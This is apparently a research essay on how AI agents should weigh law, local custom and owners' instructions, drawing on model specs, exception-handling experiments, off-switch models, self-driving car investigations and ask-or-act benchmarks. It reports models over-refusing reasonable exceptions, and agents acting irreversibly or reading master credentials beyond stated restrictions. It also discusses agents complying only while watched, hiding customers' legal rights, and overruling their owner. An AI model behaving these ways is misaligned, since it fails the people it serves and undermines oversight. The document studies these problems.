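AI companies mostly take a third position, in which the agent follows its principal's instructions within limits that the company sets. The Model Spec, which sets out OpenAI's limits, ranks instructions by authority in its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Most are prohibitions, including one on breaking the law. OpenAI's other rules come next, followed by instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, and then instructions from the user. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate does not also have to ask for swearing.

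The shop's deadline would be an instruction from the business, so it would outrank anything the customer asked for. OpenAI gave businesses wide latitude, reasoning that customers will leave businesses whose rules are too restrictive. A record showing that staff ignore the deadline would normally have no authority, because the model would find it through a tool, such as a search of past refunds. But according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 2025 version let models treat some tool results as having implicit authority if this fitted the user's intentions and avoided unintended side effects.

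The refund record could also be evidence of what the owner meant. OpenAI told its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to set aside an instruction they suspected was a mistake. But in OpenAI's own consumer products, adapting a model to local custom could change only the guidelines, unless local law required more.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should now follow relevant social norms by default, and that there is new guidance on how they should use memories and other context to understand what people want. A shop agent's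 notes about late refunds would be one example of such context. Because the norm applies only by default, an explicit instruction from the owner would presumably override it.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. A policy that the owner wrote but the staff ignore is a fairly hard case, because it is unclear whether the owner has changed her mind or has not noticed.

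Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement and less on ranked rules. Anthropic asks Claude to treat a business's instructions much as a new employee would treat a manager's, and to assume that an odd instruction has a legitimate reason if one is plausible. For example, an airline might tell Claude not to discuss the weather. A sensible employee would guess that the airline does not want to seem to be predicting delays.

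Claude should meet standards that people expect but do not mention, such as sticking to the programming language the user's code is already in. More generally, Anthropic wants Claude to have a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. This caution protects people from an agent with an eccentric theory of ethics. It is less useful when the agent is new to a place with unusual norms, because the locals may not follow the convention Claude falls back on.

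Anthropic does not let a business use Claude to break consumer protection law against its customers. Claude should also tell customers what it cannot help with, whatever the business's instructions, so they can look for help elsewhere. Anthropic wants conscience and professional standards to act as a backstop where the law would allow something terrible.

### How models handled exceptions

Both companies want their models to respect the purpose of an instruction. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether models bend a policy when following it exactly seems unreasonable. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and six versions of an exception to it. In one, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs from $10.01 to $25, depending on the version. They showed one version of each scenario to 303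 Americans recruited online, and every version to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

When the flour cost one cent too much, 92.3% of people bought it. In another scenario, a customer's shirt had arrived torn, and the company took back shirts only in their original condition. In that case, 72.7% of people would have processed the return, but the models refused the vast majority of the time. People also considered the size of the exception. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models tended to refuse both.

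People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and exception, than Anthropic's in 58, than Meta's in 55 and than Google's in 48.

Prompting the models to reason more helped little. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason according to virtue ethics, it refused to spend the extra cent and justified the refusal as respect for the friend's wishes. Prompting the smaller GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

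Fine-tuning on people's answers worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained some models on yes-or-no answers alone and others on answers with the person's explanation. They also tested the second group on scenarios that were not in its training.

| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
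| After training on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| After training on explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| After training on explanations, in unfamiliar scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. GPT-4o's results support this, since 50 explanations helped it more than 303 yes-or-no answers did, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of scenarios. Gemini did a little better with the yes-or-no answers. It also did better in unfamiliar scenarios than in those it had trained on, which is odd if it was learning how people reason about each case. DiSorbo and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the models had just become more lenient.

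The yes-or-no format probably makes the models look less sensible than they would in practice. A person in the shop could text the friend about the extra cent, and GPT-4o did suggest telling the friend about the price. The models are also old, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the paper's April 2026 revision includes no models newer than the 2025 generation. There seem to be no published results on these scenarios for the models of late 2026.

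The main limitation for an agent in a real workplace is that the people in the study did not work for the shirt company and could not see what its staff usually did. A model trained on their answers learns how flexible Americans on a survey website are, which is a better starting point than never bending the rules. But a pharmacy may allow no exceptions, while the clothes shop allows a week's leeway. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may keep closer to a policy than the public would, and suggest using the same training method with specialists' judgements.

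### When to ask the owner

The shop's agent could ask the owner instead of guessing. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses a simple model to show why an agent that is unsure what a person wants should let that person decide. In the model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human choose whether to switch it off. The shop's agent has similar options with the refund: it can issue it, decline to issue it, or let the owner decide.

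Let U be what the owner would gain overall if the agent gave the refund. The agent does not know U but has some idea of how likely each value is. If it gives the refund immediately, the owner gains the average of U. If it refuses, she gains nothing. If it asks, and she knows U, she approves the refund only when U is positive, so she gains the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than she gets from the other two options, and it is more whenever the agent is unsure if U is positive or negative.

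Suppose the agent thinks the refund has a 70% chance of keeping a good customer, for a net gain of $4, and a 30% chance of encouraging people to abuse the policy, for a net loss of $6. Then giving the refund is worth 0.7 × $4 − 0.3 × $6 = $1 on average, and asking is worth 0.7 × $4 = $2.80.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the owner knows what is good for the shop and answers accordingly, and that asking her costs nothing. If each question takes up more than $1.80 of her time, the agent should give the refund without asking. If she answers wrongly at random with probability e, asking is worth $2.80 − $4.60e, which beats the agent's own judgement only if she is wrong less than 39% of the time.

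*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot can either follow each order or use all of them to infer what the person wants. If the person never makes a mistake, the obedient robot does best. Otherwise, a robot that infers the person's preferences correctly can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. For instance, if a business owner had approved nineteen late refunds and refused the twentieth, such a robot might treat the refusal as a mistake.

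This advantage depends on the robot having a good model of the person. Milli and colleagues found that the robot performs worse if it overlooks something the person cares about or misjudges how error-prone the person is. They suggest robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

### When the owner repeats the rulebook

An owner asked about day 34 may repeat her policy without thinking about the customer. The agent then learns only the policy, which it already knew. If she does this with probability q and otherwise answers correctly, asking is worth (1 − q) × $2.80, so asking is better than giving the refund immediately only if q is below about 64%.

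These mistakes are also harder to correct than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many orders, because an owner who repeats the rulebook makes the same mistake every time. An agent that assumes her mistakes are random would become more certain that she wants a strict deadline, even as her staff kept ignoring it in front of her. To avoid this, the agent has to consider that she may be repeating the policy, and look for evidence that would distinguish this from a real preference. What she did the last time she noticed a late refund would be more informative than ten more answers about the deadline.

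But an agent that does consider this possibility may start to overrule her. Suppose it thinks q is 80%. If she says no, its confidence that the refund would be good for the shop falls only from 70% to 65%, and giving the refund against her instructions would still be worth about 51 cents on average. An agent that based its decision only on this average would ask her, ignore her answer and give the refund.

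A good employee would not do that, because the owner's answer is more than evidence about U. She owns the shop, and she has to pay for the refund and answer for the policy. An employee who thought the owner was speaking from habit would tell her that staff usually allow an extra week, and ask whether she wanted to stop that. If she said yes, the employee would refuse the refund. This protects the owner from an agent that is too confident in its theory of what she meant, but it loses her some customers when the theory was right.

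### Three versions of the refund

The positions agree more often than their supporters' arguments suggest. In this table, "local norm" means what the shop's staff expect of each other.

| Situation | Law first | Local norm | Principal within the developer's limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shirt is sound, it is day 34, and the owner has said nothing about late returns | Either answer is legal, so look elsewhere | Give the refund | Give it if the owner evidently knows about the practice, otherwise ask her |
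| The same, but the owner has told the agent to make no exceptions, whatever the staff do | Either answer is legal, so look elsewhere | Give the refund | Refuse, and tell the customer that it cannot help |
| The shirt arrived torn, and the law entitles the customer to a refund | Give the refund | Give the refund | Give the refund, whatever the policy |

The positions conflict directly only in the second situation. The owner has the better claim there because she knows about the practice, has rejected it, and the money is hers. A supporter of the local norm could reply that customers have come to rely on the extra week. That reply is strong if an employee promised a particular customer that day 34 would be fine, since she might otherwise have come in sooner. It is weaker for a customer who merely hoped to get the extra week.

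In the first situation, the practice matters because the owner left something unsaid. She may never have decided that day 34 was too late, and may have picked 30 days because other shops did, relying on her staff to be reasonable. If so, an agent that refuses is following her policy but probably not her wishes. An unsure agent also can't treat refusing as a neutral default, because the customer still leaves without her money.

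### Understanding a norm without caring about it

A common objection to all three positions is that an agent can understand laws, norms or instructions and still not follow them. In the off-switch game, the agent gains from asking because its goal is to do what the owner wants and it is unsure what that is. If it had a different goal, such as keeping total refunds low, and knew how to achieve it, her answer would be of no use. The agent would then ask only when not asking would get it into trouble.

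Hernandez Delgado warns that law-following AI may show "performative compliance", in which agents obey the law during tests and stop when oversight weakens. Legal duties alone do not solve this, because a fine deters a person who wants to keep her money, but it is not clear what would deter an agent. The law can still penalise the companies that build and use agents, which gives them a reason to test agents properly, but a company can only correct the violations it discovers.

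The objection is weaker if training changes what agents do as well as what they know. In the exceptions experiments, the fine-tuned models became better at predicting what people would decide and also made different decisions themselves, including in scenarios that were new to them. But they were answering hypothetical questions, and nothing in the experiments rewarded them for refusing.

For a harder test, the shop could reward the agent for keeping refunds low, then have someone pose as a customer whose shirt arrived torn and who does not know that the law entitles her to a refund. An agent that understood the law but was not committed to following it would have an incentive to mention only the 30-day policy.

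## Self-driving cars between traffic law and driving custom

Companies that build self-driving cars have already had to choose between following traffic law and driving as people commonly do. Traffic law is detailed, but drivers openly depart from it in ways that vary from place to place. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate when a company's software breaks the law, and it publishes many of the documents from these investigations.

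Most of these documents concern two companies, Waymo and Tesla. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it and remains legally responsible. Tesla also has a smaller fleet of driverless Robotaxis.

### The customs a car meets

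On many roads, most drivers go slightly over the speed limit, and anyone who keeps to it soon has a line of cars behind them. At a stop sign with nobody in sight, many drivers slow to little more than walking pace and carry on, which Americans call a rolling stop. Some customs are local. In Pittsburgh, a driver turning left often goes as soon as the light turns green, and oncoming drivers hold back even though they legally have the right of way.

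For a car that knows only the law, some of these customs matter more than others. If it stops completely at an empty junction, it loses a few seconds and perhaps annoys the driver behind. If it takes its legal priority in Pittsburgh, it may hit a turning driver who expected it to wait. A car that had learned the Pittsburgh custom and tried it elsewhere would be in even more danger, because it would turn across drivers who did not intend to wait.

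In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024), a professor of human–computer interaction, explains that drivers also negotiate through movement, using it to make and accept offers, show urgency and ask for things. For example, a driver who slows down early and leaves a gap is inviting someone to pull out. Traffic law may determine who has priority, but it doesn't cover how drivers offer that priority to others.

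Researchers can measure some driving customs from overhead recordings. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) used such recordings of a junction beside a zebra crossing in Aachen, Germany. It measured yielding by how long drivers spent slowing down, and compared drivers who met pedestrians or cyclists with drivers who met nobody. The recordings don't reveal whether a driver slowed down to be courteous, to obey the law or to avoid a collision.

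### Cars that miss an offer

In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied how self-driving cars cope with these negotiations. They used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023), and examined individual sequences in depth instead of counting events across many. In the videos, Waymo and Tesla cars sometimes did not give way when they should have, and sometimes did not go when another road user gave way to them.

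The second mistake holds up traffic. Suppose a driver slows to let a self-driving car out of a side road. If the car treats the slowing vehicle as a hazard and waits, the driver may take this as a refusal and start moving, just as the car's software registers the road as clear. The car can also appear to offer the right of way by accident. If it slows because its software can't identify a shadow, a pedestrian may think it is letting her cross.

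In an article for The Conversation, Brown adds that these cars often stop where they are when something seems wrong, even in the middle of the road or near emergency vehicles. This can create a bigger problem for everyone else, even though stopping seems cautious.

People upload videos because something interesting happened, so this study cannot show how often cars make such mistakes. The software has also changed a lot since 2023. Brown still considered the problem important in early 2026, when he told Stockholm University that a computer-controlled car has to understand social interactions on the road.

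Waymo has tried to make its cars less timid. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo's taxis in San Francisco had become noticeably more assertive, and that the company considered this necessary because passive cars disrupted busy traffic. Much of this change is probably legal, since a car can take its turn promptly at a four-way stop and still obey every rule. But passengers and other drivers also reported manoeuvres that were closer to the limits of the law, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether the company intended them.

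### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla copied one illegal custom on purpose. On 20 October 2020, it sent a software update to a small group of customers who were testing FSD, and the update let their cars roll through some stop signs. Tesla later described the feature in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). A car would pass through a junction without stopping only if all of the following were true:

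- The driver had turned the feature on.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph, or about 9 km/h.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was good enough on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car would stop completely. These conditions fairly describe when a careful human driver might roll through a stop sign, and they are stricter than many drivers' habits. However, the feature worked the same way whether or not people in a given town rolled through stop signs, so Tesla had copied a general American habit rather than a local norm.

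Tesla met NHTSA to discuss the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, 15 months after the first release, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature with another update. It called the decision voluntary, although NHTSA can order a recall.

The stated reason for the recall was that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature, so the recall was based on the purpose of the rule rather than evidence of harm.

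A good argument for that decision is that a full stop gives a driver time to notice a cyclist they missed on the approach, while Tesla's conditions depended on the software having already detected everyone. The rule is most useful when the software has missed someone. A supporter of the feature could reply that human drivers have the same weakness and that police mostly ignore them.

But a driver who rolls through a stop sign is deciding about one junction, whereas Tesla had decided in advance for thousands of cars and had written the decision down. The norm of tolerating rolling stops worked only while nobody had to put it into words, because police can overlook a human driver's rolling stop without approving of it, but a regulator that knew about Tesla's list and did nothing would have come close to granting permission.

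The problem continued after the earlier recall, and in February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the FSD test software. Fortune (2023) reports that the examples in the recall notice included cars that did not come to a complete stop, and that the software did not always follow speed limits.

### The investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations, which covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports fall mainly into these groups, and some belong to more than one:

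| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports filed by Tesla | Media reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Almost all of these incidents look like failures to follow a rule that law and custom share, so they are weak evidence about whether a car should imitate other drivers. Drivers do not expect each other to wait at a red light and then drive into cross traffic, as at least some of these cars appear to have done. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the software was misreading something there. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed the problem at that junction.

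Because FSD requires a supervising driver, NHTSA is asking whether the system gives that person enough warning to intervene. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and also adds violations at railway crossings. NHTSA asked for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for Tesla's view of whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash.

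Tesla asked for more time, partly because staff still had to check 8,313 records by hand, and NHTSA extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February 2026. On 20 February, it granted another partial extension. In September 2026, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, said the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA defect investigation, with no recall. A separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility moved to the next stage in March 2026.

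A fatal crash in New Jersey may also be relevant. In July 2025, a Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign and hit another car, killing its 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla marked the car's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in its report to NHTSA. Companies have to file such a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the report does not establish that the software drove past the sign. The crash was still under investigation in September 2026.

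### Speeding, and where custom stops allowing it

Tesla has also copied the habit of driving above the speed limit. In 2025 it offered an FSD setting called "Mad Max", which allows higher speeds and soon attracted NHTSA's attention. Lambert (2026) notes in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that videos of the Robotaxi launch in Austin in June 2025 showed cars exceeding the limit.

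On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Robotaxis speed through active school zones. The evidence so far is thin. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, in a fleet of about 1,000 cars. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a defect investigation.

If the allegation is correct, the cars have broken the custom as well as the law. Drivers who tolerate 40 mph in a 35 mph zone generally do not tolerate speeding outside a school when children are leaving. Such exceptions matter more than the habit, and a system that learned only that people drive somewhat faster than the signs allow would miss them.

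### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video showed one of the company's taxis driving around such a bus in Atlanta. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six.

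The recall Waymo filed on 10 December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). The defect could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Drivers ordinarily do this behind a parked delivery van, pausing to check the road before going round it. The software may have been applying the usual custom for stationary vehicles to school buses, which are an exception, but the cause is not publicly established.

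Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterwards.

This is worrying, but the update may still have helped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is hidden, and a comparison would also need the number of buses the cars met before and after the update. Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citations since March is also weak evidence, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a missing citation may only mean nobody recorded the violation. The Machine Record notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, but this offers little reassurance, since the space shuttle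 had also never lost a crew before Challenger.

### How police cite a car without a driver

Traffic law relies on penalizing drivers, which is difficult when a car has none. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when assessing whether a car has obeyed traffic law.

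Unlike a ticket to a driver, a notice to a company could in principle prevent thousands of violations, because the company can change the behaviour of every car at once. But the other road users who enforce custom with horns and gestures have no such way to reach the company. A driver who honks at a hesitant taxi teaches it nothing unless the company records the honk and works out what caused it.

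### Whether following custom made the cars safer

A car that drives as others expect should be easier to predict, which is a sensible reason to copy some customs. The rolling-stop recall doesn't test this reasoning. If there are no crashes in n rolling stops, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3/n, so a million rolling stops without a crash would be compatible with a rate of three crashes per million. Tesla's filing doesn't include the number of rolling stops or the crash rate when the same cars stopped fully, so it can't be used to tell whether the custom was dangerous, harmless or helpful.

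General safety statistics don't show the effect of copying custom either. Sina reports Tesla's figure of one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD, along with critics' objection that many of these miles are on easy motorways. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla's safety claims were misleading. Even perfect figures would only compare FSD with human drivers. To isolate the effect of copying custom, a company would have to compare two versions of the same software on the same roads, one that follows custom and one that follows the law.

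NHTSA's tolerance is also hard to interpret. The rolling stop lasted for 15 months, but the filing records no meeting about it until the last two weeks, so the agency may never have approved of it. NHTSA can also act more easily against some mistakes than others. It can readily describe an illegal manoeuvre as a defect, but a car that never takes the gaps other drivers leave for it at junctions may irritate drivers across a city without breaking any rule. In 2022 the agency opened an investigation into robotaxis from Cruise, a rival company, that braked too hard or got stuck in traffic, so it can investigate timid driving when it creates a hazard.

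Most workplaces have no comparable oversight. If a care robot skipped a required check because the staff did, no federal agency would collect complaints, demand a 30-second timeline and ask the maker whether the fix had worked. An office or shop may also have no rule as clear as a stop sign for an outsider to judge the agent by. The agent's makers would learn about a badly chosen custom mainly from the people affected, some of whom would not know that anything had happened.

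## Acting while the norm is uncertain

An AI agent in an office can usually ask a colleague about a norm, whereas a self-driving car can't stop at a junction to ask other drivers what they expect. Suppose an agent looks after a design firm's shared drive and finds a folder that someone in another team made and nobody has opened for a year. No rule covers old folders, but the staff may have a norm of leaving each other's folders alone. The agent can remove the folder, leave it there or ask.

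### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the probability that clearing the folder breaks a norm, L the loss if it does, B the benefit if it doesn't, and c the loss from asking a question that gets a correct answer.

| Choice | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| Act | (1 − p)B − pL |
| Hold back | 0 |
| Ask, and act only if the answer is yes | (1 − p)B − c |

Asking is better than acting when pL is greater than c, and better than holding back when (1 − p)B is greater than c. If B is 10 minutes of staff time, L is 40 minutes and c is 2 minutes, asking is better than acting when p is above 2/40, or 0.05, and better than holding back when 1 − p is above 2/10, which means p is below 0.8. The agent should therefore act if p is below 0.05, ask if p is between 0.05 and 0.8, and hold back if p is above 0.8.

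An agent that can't ask should act only if p is below B/(B + L), which is 0.2 here. Asking is most useful when p equals this threshold, because acting and holding back are then equally good. Even then, a correct answer is worth only 8 minutes, so the agent should never ask a question that takes more time than that.

This calculation counts holding back as zero, which is wrong if people expect the agent to act. If colleagues will be annoyed to find the drive full, the agent should add that annoyance to B.

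### Changing one assumption at a time

If the drive has 20 similar folders and one answer covers them all, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.0025 and 0.99. The lower limit is a little too low, because an agent that acted without asking would probably stop after the first complaint. An agent should still ask most often in its first weeks in a new place, when it can reuse each answer many times.

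*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person, and counts the interruption to that person separately from the effort of answering and the wait for an answer. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. It can also search for the answer itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance that old messages settle the question about folders, and each search finds the answer half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. If a search takes half a minute and a question takes two, a search is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 25%. Ignoring delays, the agent should search once and then ask.

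Colleagues' answers may be wrong because they give the official rule or misjudge what others think. If 10% of answers are wrong, in either direction, the agent should ask only when p is between about 0.08 and 0.54. If more than 37.5% of answers are wrong, it should never ask.

People may also err mostly toward approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to run something. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss, although the testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to justify asking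 less often.

Suppose the design firm's staff approve every harmless request and refuse only 13.6% of the harmful ones. Asking is then never the best choice, because it beats acting only if p is above 0.37 and beats holding back only if p is below 0.18. A needless question therefore does more harm than the loss of two minutes, because it makes people less careful with the next one. The kind of question also matters, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The agent might do better to show its colleagues one plan for the whole drive than to ask about each folder.

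If the agent would delete the folder permanently and the loss could be 400 minutes, it should act without asking only if p is below 0.005. If the only person who could answer is away until tomorrow and waiting would lose another three minutes, that limit rises to 0.0125. Even then, waiting is usually better, because deletion can't be undone and the agent can still do it tomorrow.

**A small test.** The agent could instead move the folder to the bin, where it stays for 30 days, and tell the folder's owner that it will restore the folder on request and apologise. Suppose this brings the full benefit, and a violation wastes only 5 minutes because the owner always objects in time. The test is then better than asking when 5p is less than 2, that is, when p is below 0.4.

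This result depends heavily on the owner objecting in time. If half of the owners don't notice until the folder has gone for good, the average loss from a violation is 22.5 minutes, and the test is better than asking only when p is below about 0.09. Some acts also seem reversible but aren't. An agent that opens a colleague's private file can close it again, but it has already invaded her privacy. And the owner never agreed to be part of a test, so even one that risks little of their time can be rude.

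| Case | Act | Ask | Hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, used once | p below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| Answer covers 20 folders | below 0.0025 | 0.0025 to 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| One answer in ten is wrong | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.54 | above 0.54 |
| Staff refuse only 13.6% of harmful requests | below 0.20 | never | above 0.20 |
| Loss is 400 minutes | below 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |
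| Small test, owner always objects in time | test below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.80 | above 0.80 |

### When the probability is wrong

An agent is well calibrated if, of the actions it gives a 10% chance of breaking a norm, about 10% do. Poor calibration matters most when it pushes the agent across one of these limits. Suppose p is really 0.3, so that asking gains 5 minutes on average. An agent that believes p is 0.1 will still ask, so its error loses nothing. If it believes p is 0.03, it will act and lose 5 minutes on average, which is 10 minutes worse than asking. If it believes p is 0.9, it will hold back and miss the 5 minutes it would have gained by asking, and nobody may ever notice the mistake.

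Good calibration is not enough. If one action in ten breaks a norm, an agent that gives every action a 10% chance of breaking one is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell risky actions from safe ones and will ask about everything.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets an agent decide when to ask even if its stated probabilities are poor. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that planned with a language model. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The basic method has four steps:

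1. The model lists possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect a calibration set, such as 400 similar situations in which they know the right action. For each one, they record 1 minus the model's confidence in that action.
3. They sort these 400 numbers from smallest to largest. If they want the robot to be right 85% of the time, they take the 341st number, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341.
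4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus that number. It acts if one option remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

If the 341st number is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. With confidences of 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal bowl, it would keep both and ask. With 0.9 and 0.05, it would keep only the plastic bowl and go ahead.

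In a real kitchen, a robot using this method asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for a simpler method that planned equally well. It completed 76% of its tasks, compared with 51% when it never asked. A model with a strong bias towards certain answer letters still reached the target for correct plans, but its poor confidence scores meant it had to ask more often, in 86% of cases.

The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the calibration set and that people answer questions faithfully. The first assumption is a serious problem for local norms, because a new workplace may differ from every place in the set. The guarantee is also only an average. If a tenth of situations involve an odd local norm, a robot could be right in 94% of the ordinary ones and 4% of the odd ones and reach 85% overall. The method also counts all errors equally, so damaging a microwave counts the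 same as putting a bowl on the wrong shelf. An agent would need a stricter target wherever L is large.

### How often current agents ask

Language-model agents sometimes act when they should ask first, and sometimes ask needlessly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The models could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Depending on the model, they acted in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where at least two of three human annotators would not have, and failed to act in 19% to 29% of those where at least two would have. These rates are rough because the annotators were computer-science students and all three agreed on only about half of the scenarios.

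Replacing a reversible action with an irreversible one, such as permanently deleting a file instead of moving it to the bin, made the models 17 to 63 percentage points less likely to act. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is a bad sign for learning norms that depend on other people's reactions.

Every model asked less often when it had to carry out the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because several things changed between the two tests, but a model's answers about what it would do are evidently a poor guide to what it does. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule about when to ask, they were between 97% and 100% accurate, but they did much worse when they had to judge for themselves.

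Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found less caution about irreversible harm. They gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance instructions, many of them vague, and turned off the software's confirmation prompts. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread to others and been irreversible. They may have been less careful than the models in Pochampally's scenarios because they had tools and were doing the work, but the tasks and models also differed.

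The agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. Part of this variation came from the software around the model. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own coding software but in only 10.5% in another program. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's software made it easier to ask.

Agents are particularly unlikely to ask about restrictions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred part of the instructions for 48 computer tasks. It tested five models in four software set-ups and judged every result by the full original instructions.

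| What the instructions lacked | Runs in which the agent asked | Runs that kept to the restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | 31.8% | 92.5% |
| A clear statement of which restrictions applied | 5.8% | 46.6% |
| Any mention of the restrictions | 4.9% | 4.7% |

With complete instructions, agents kept to the restrictions in 98.7% of runs. An agent that hasn't been told about a restriction is in the position of a newcomer among unwritten norms, though it seems harsh to blame the agent for breaking it. Agents have to notice a missing goal because they can't continue without it, but they can finish a task without noticing that a restriction is missing. They finished 77.5% of the tasks with a missing restriction, slightly more than with complete instructions. In one task, they read an account's master credentials, which they had left alone when the instructions mentioned the restriction.

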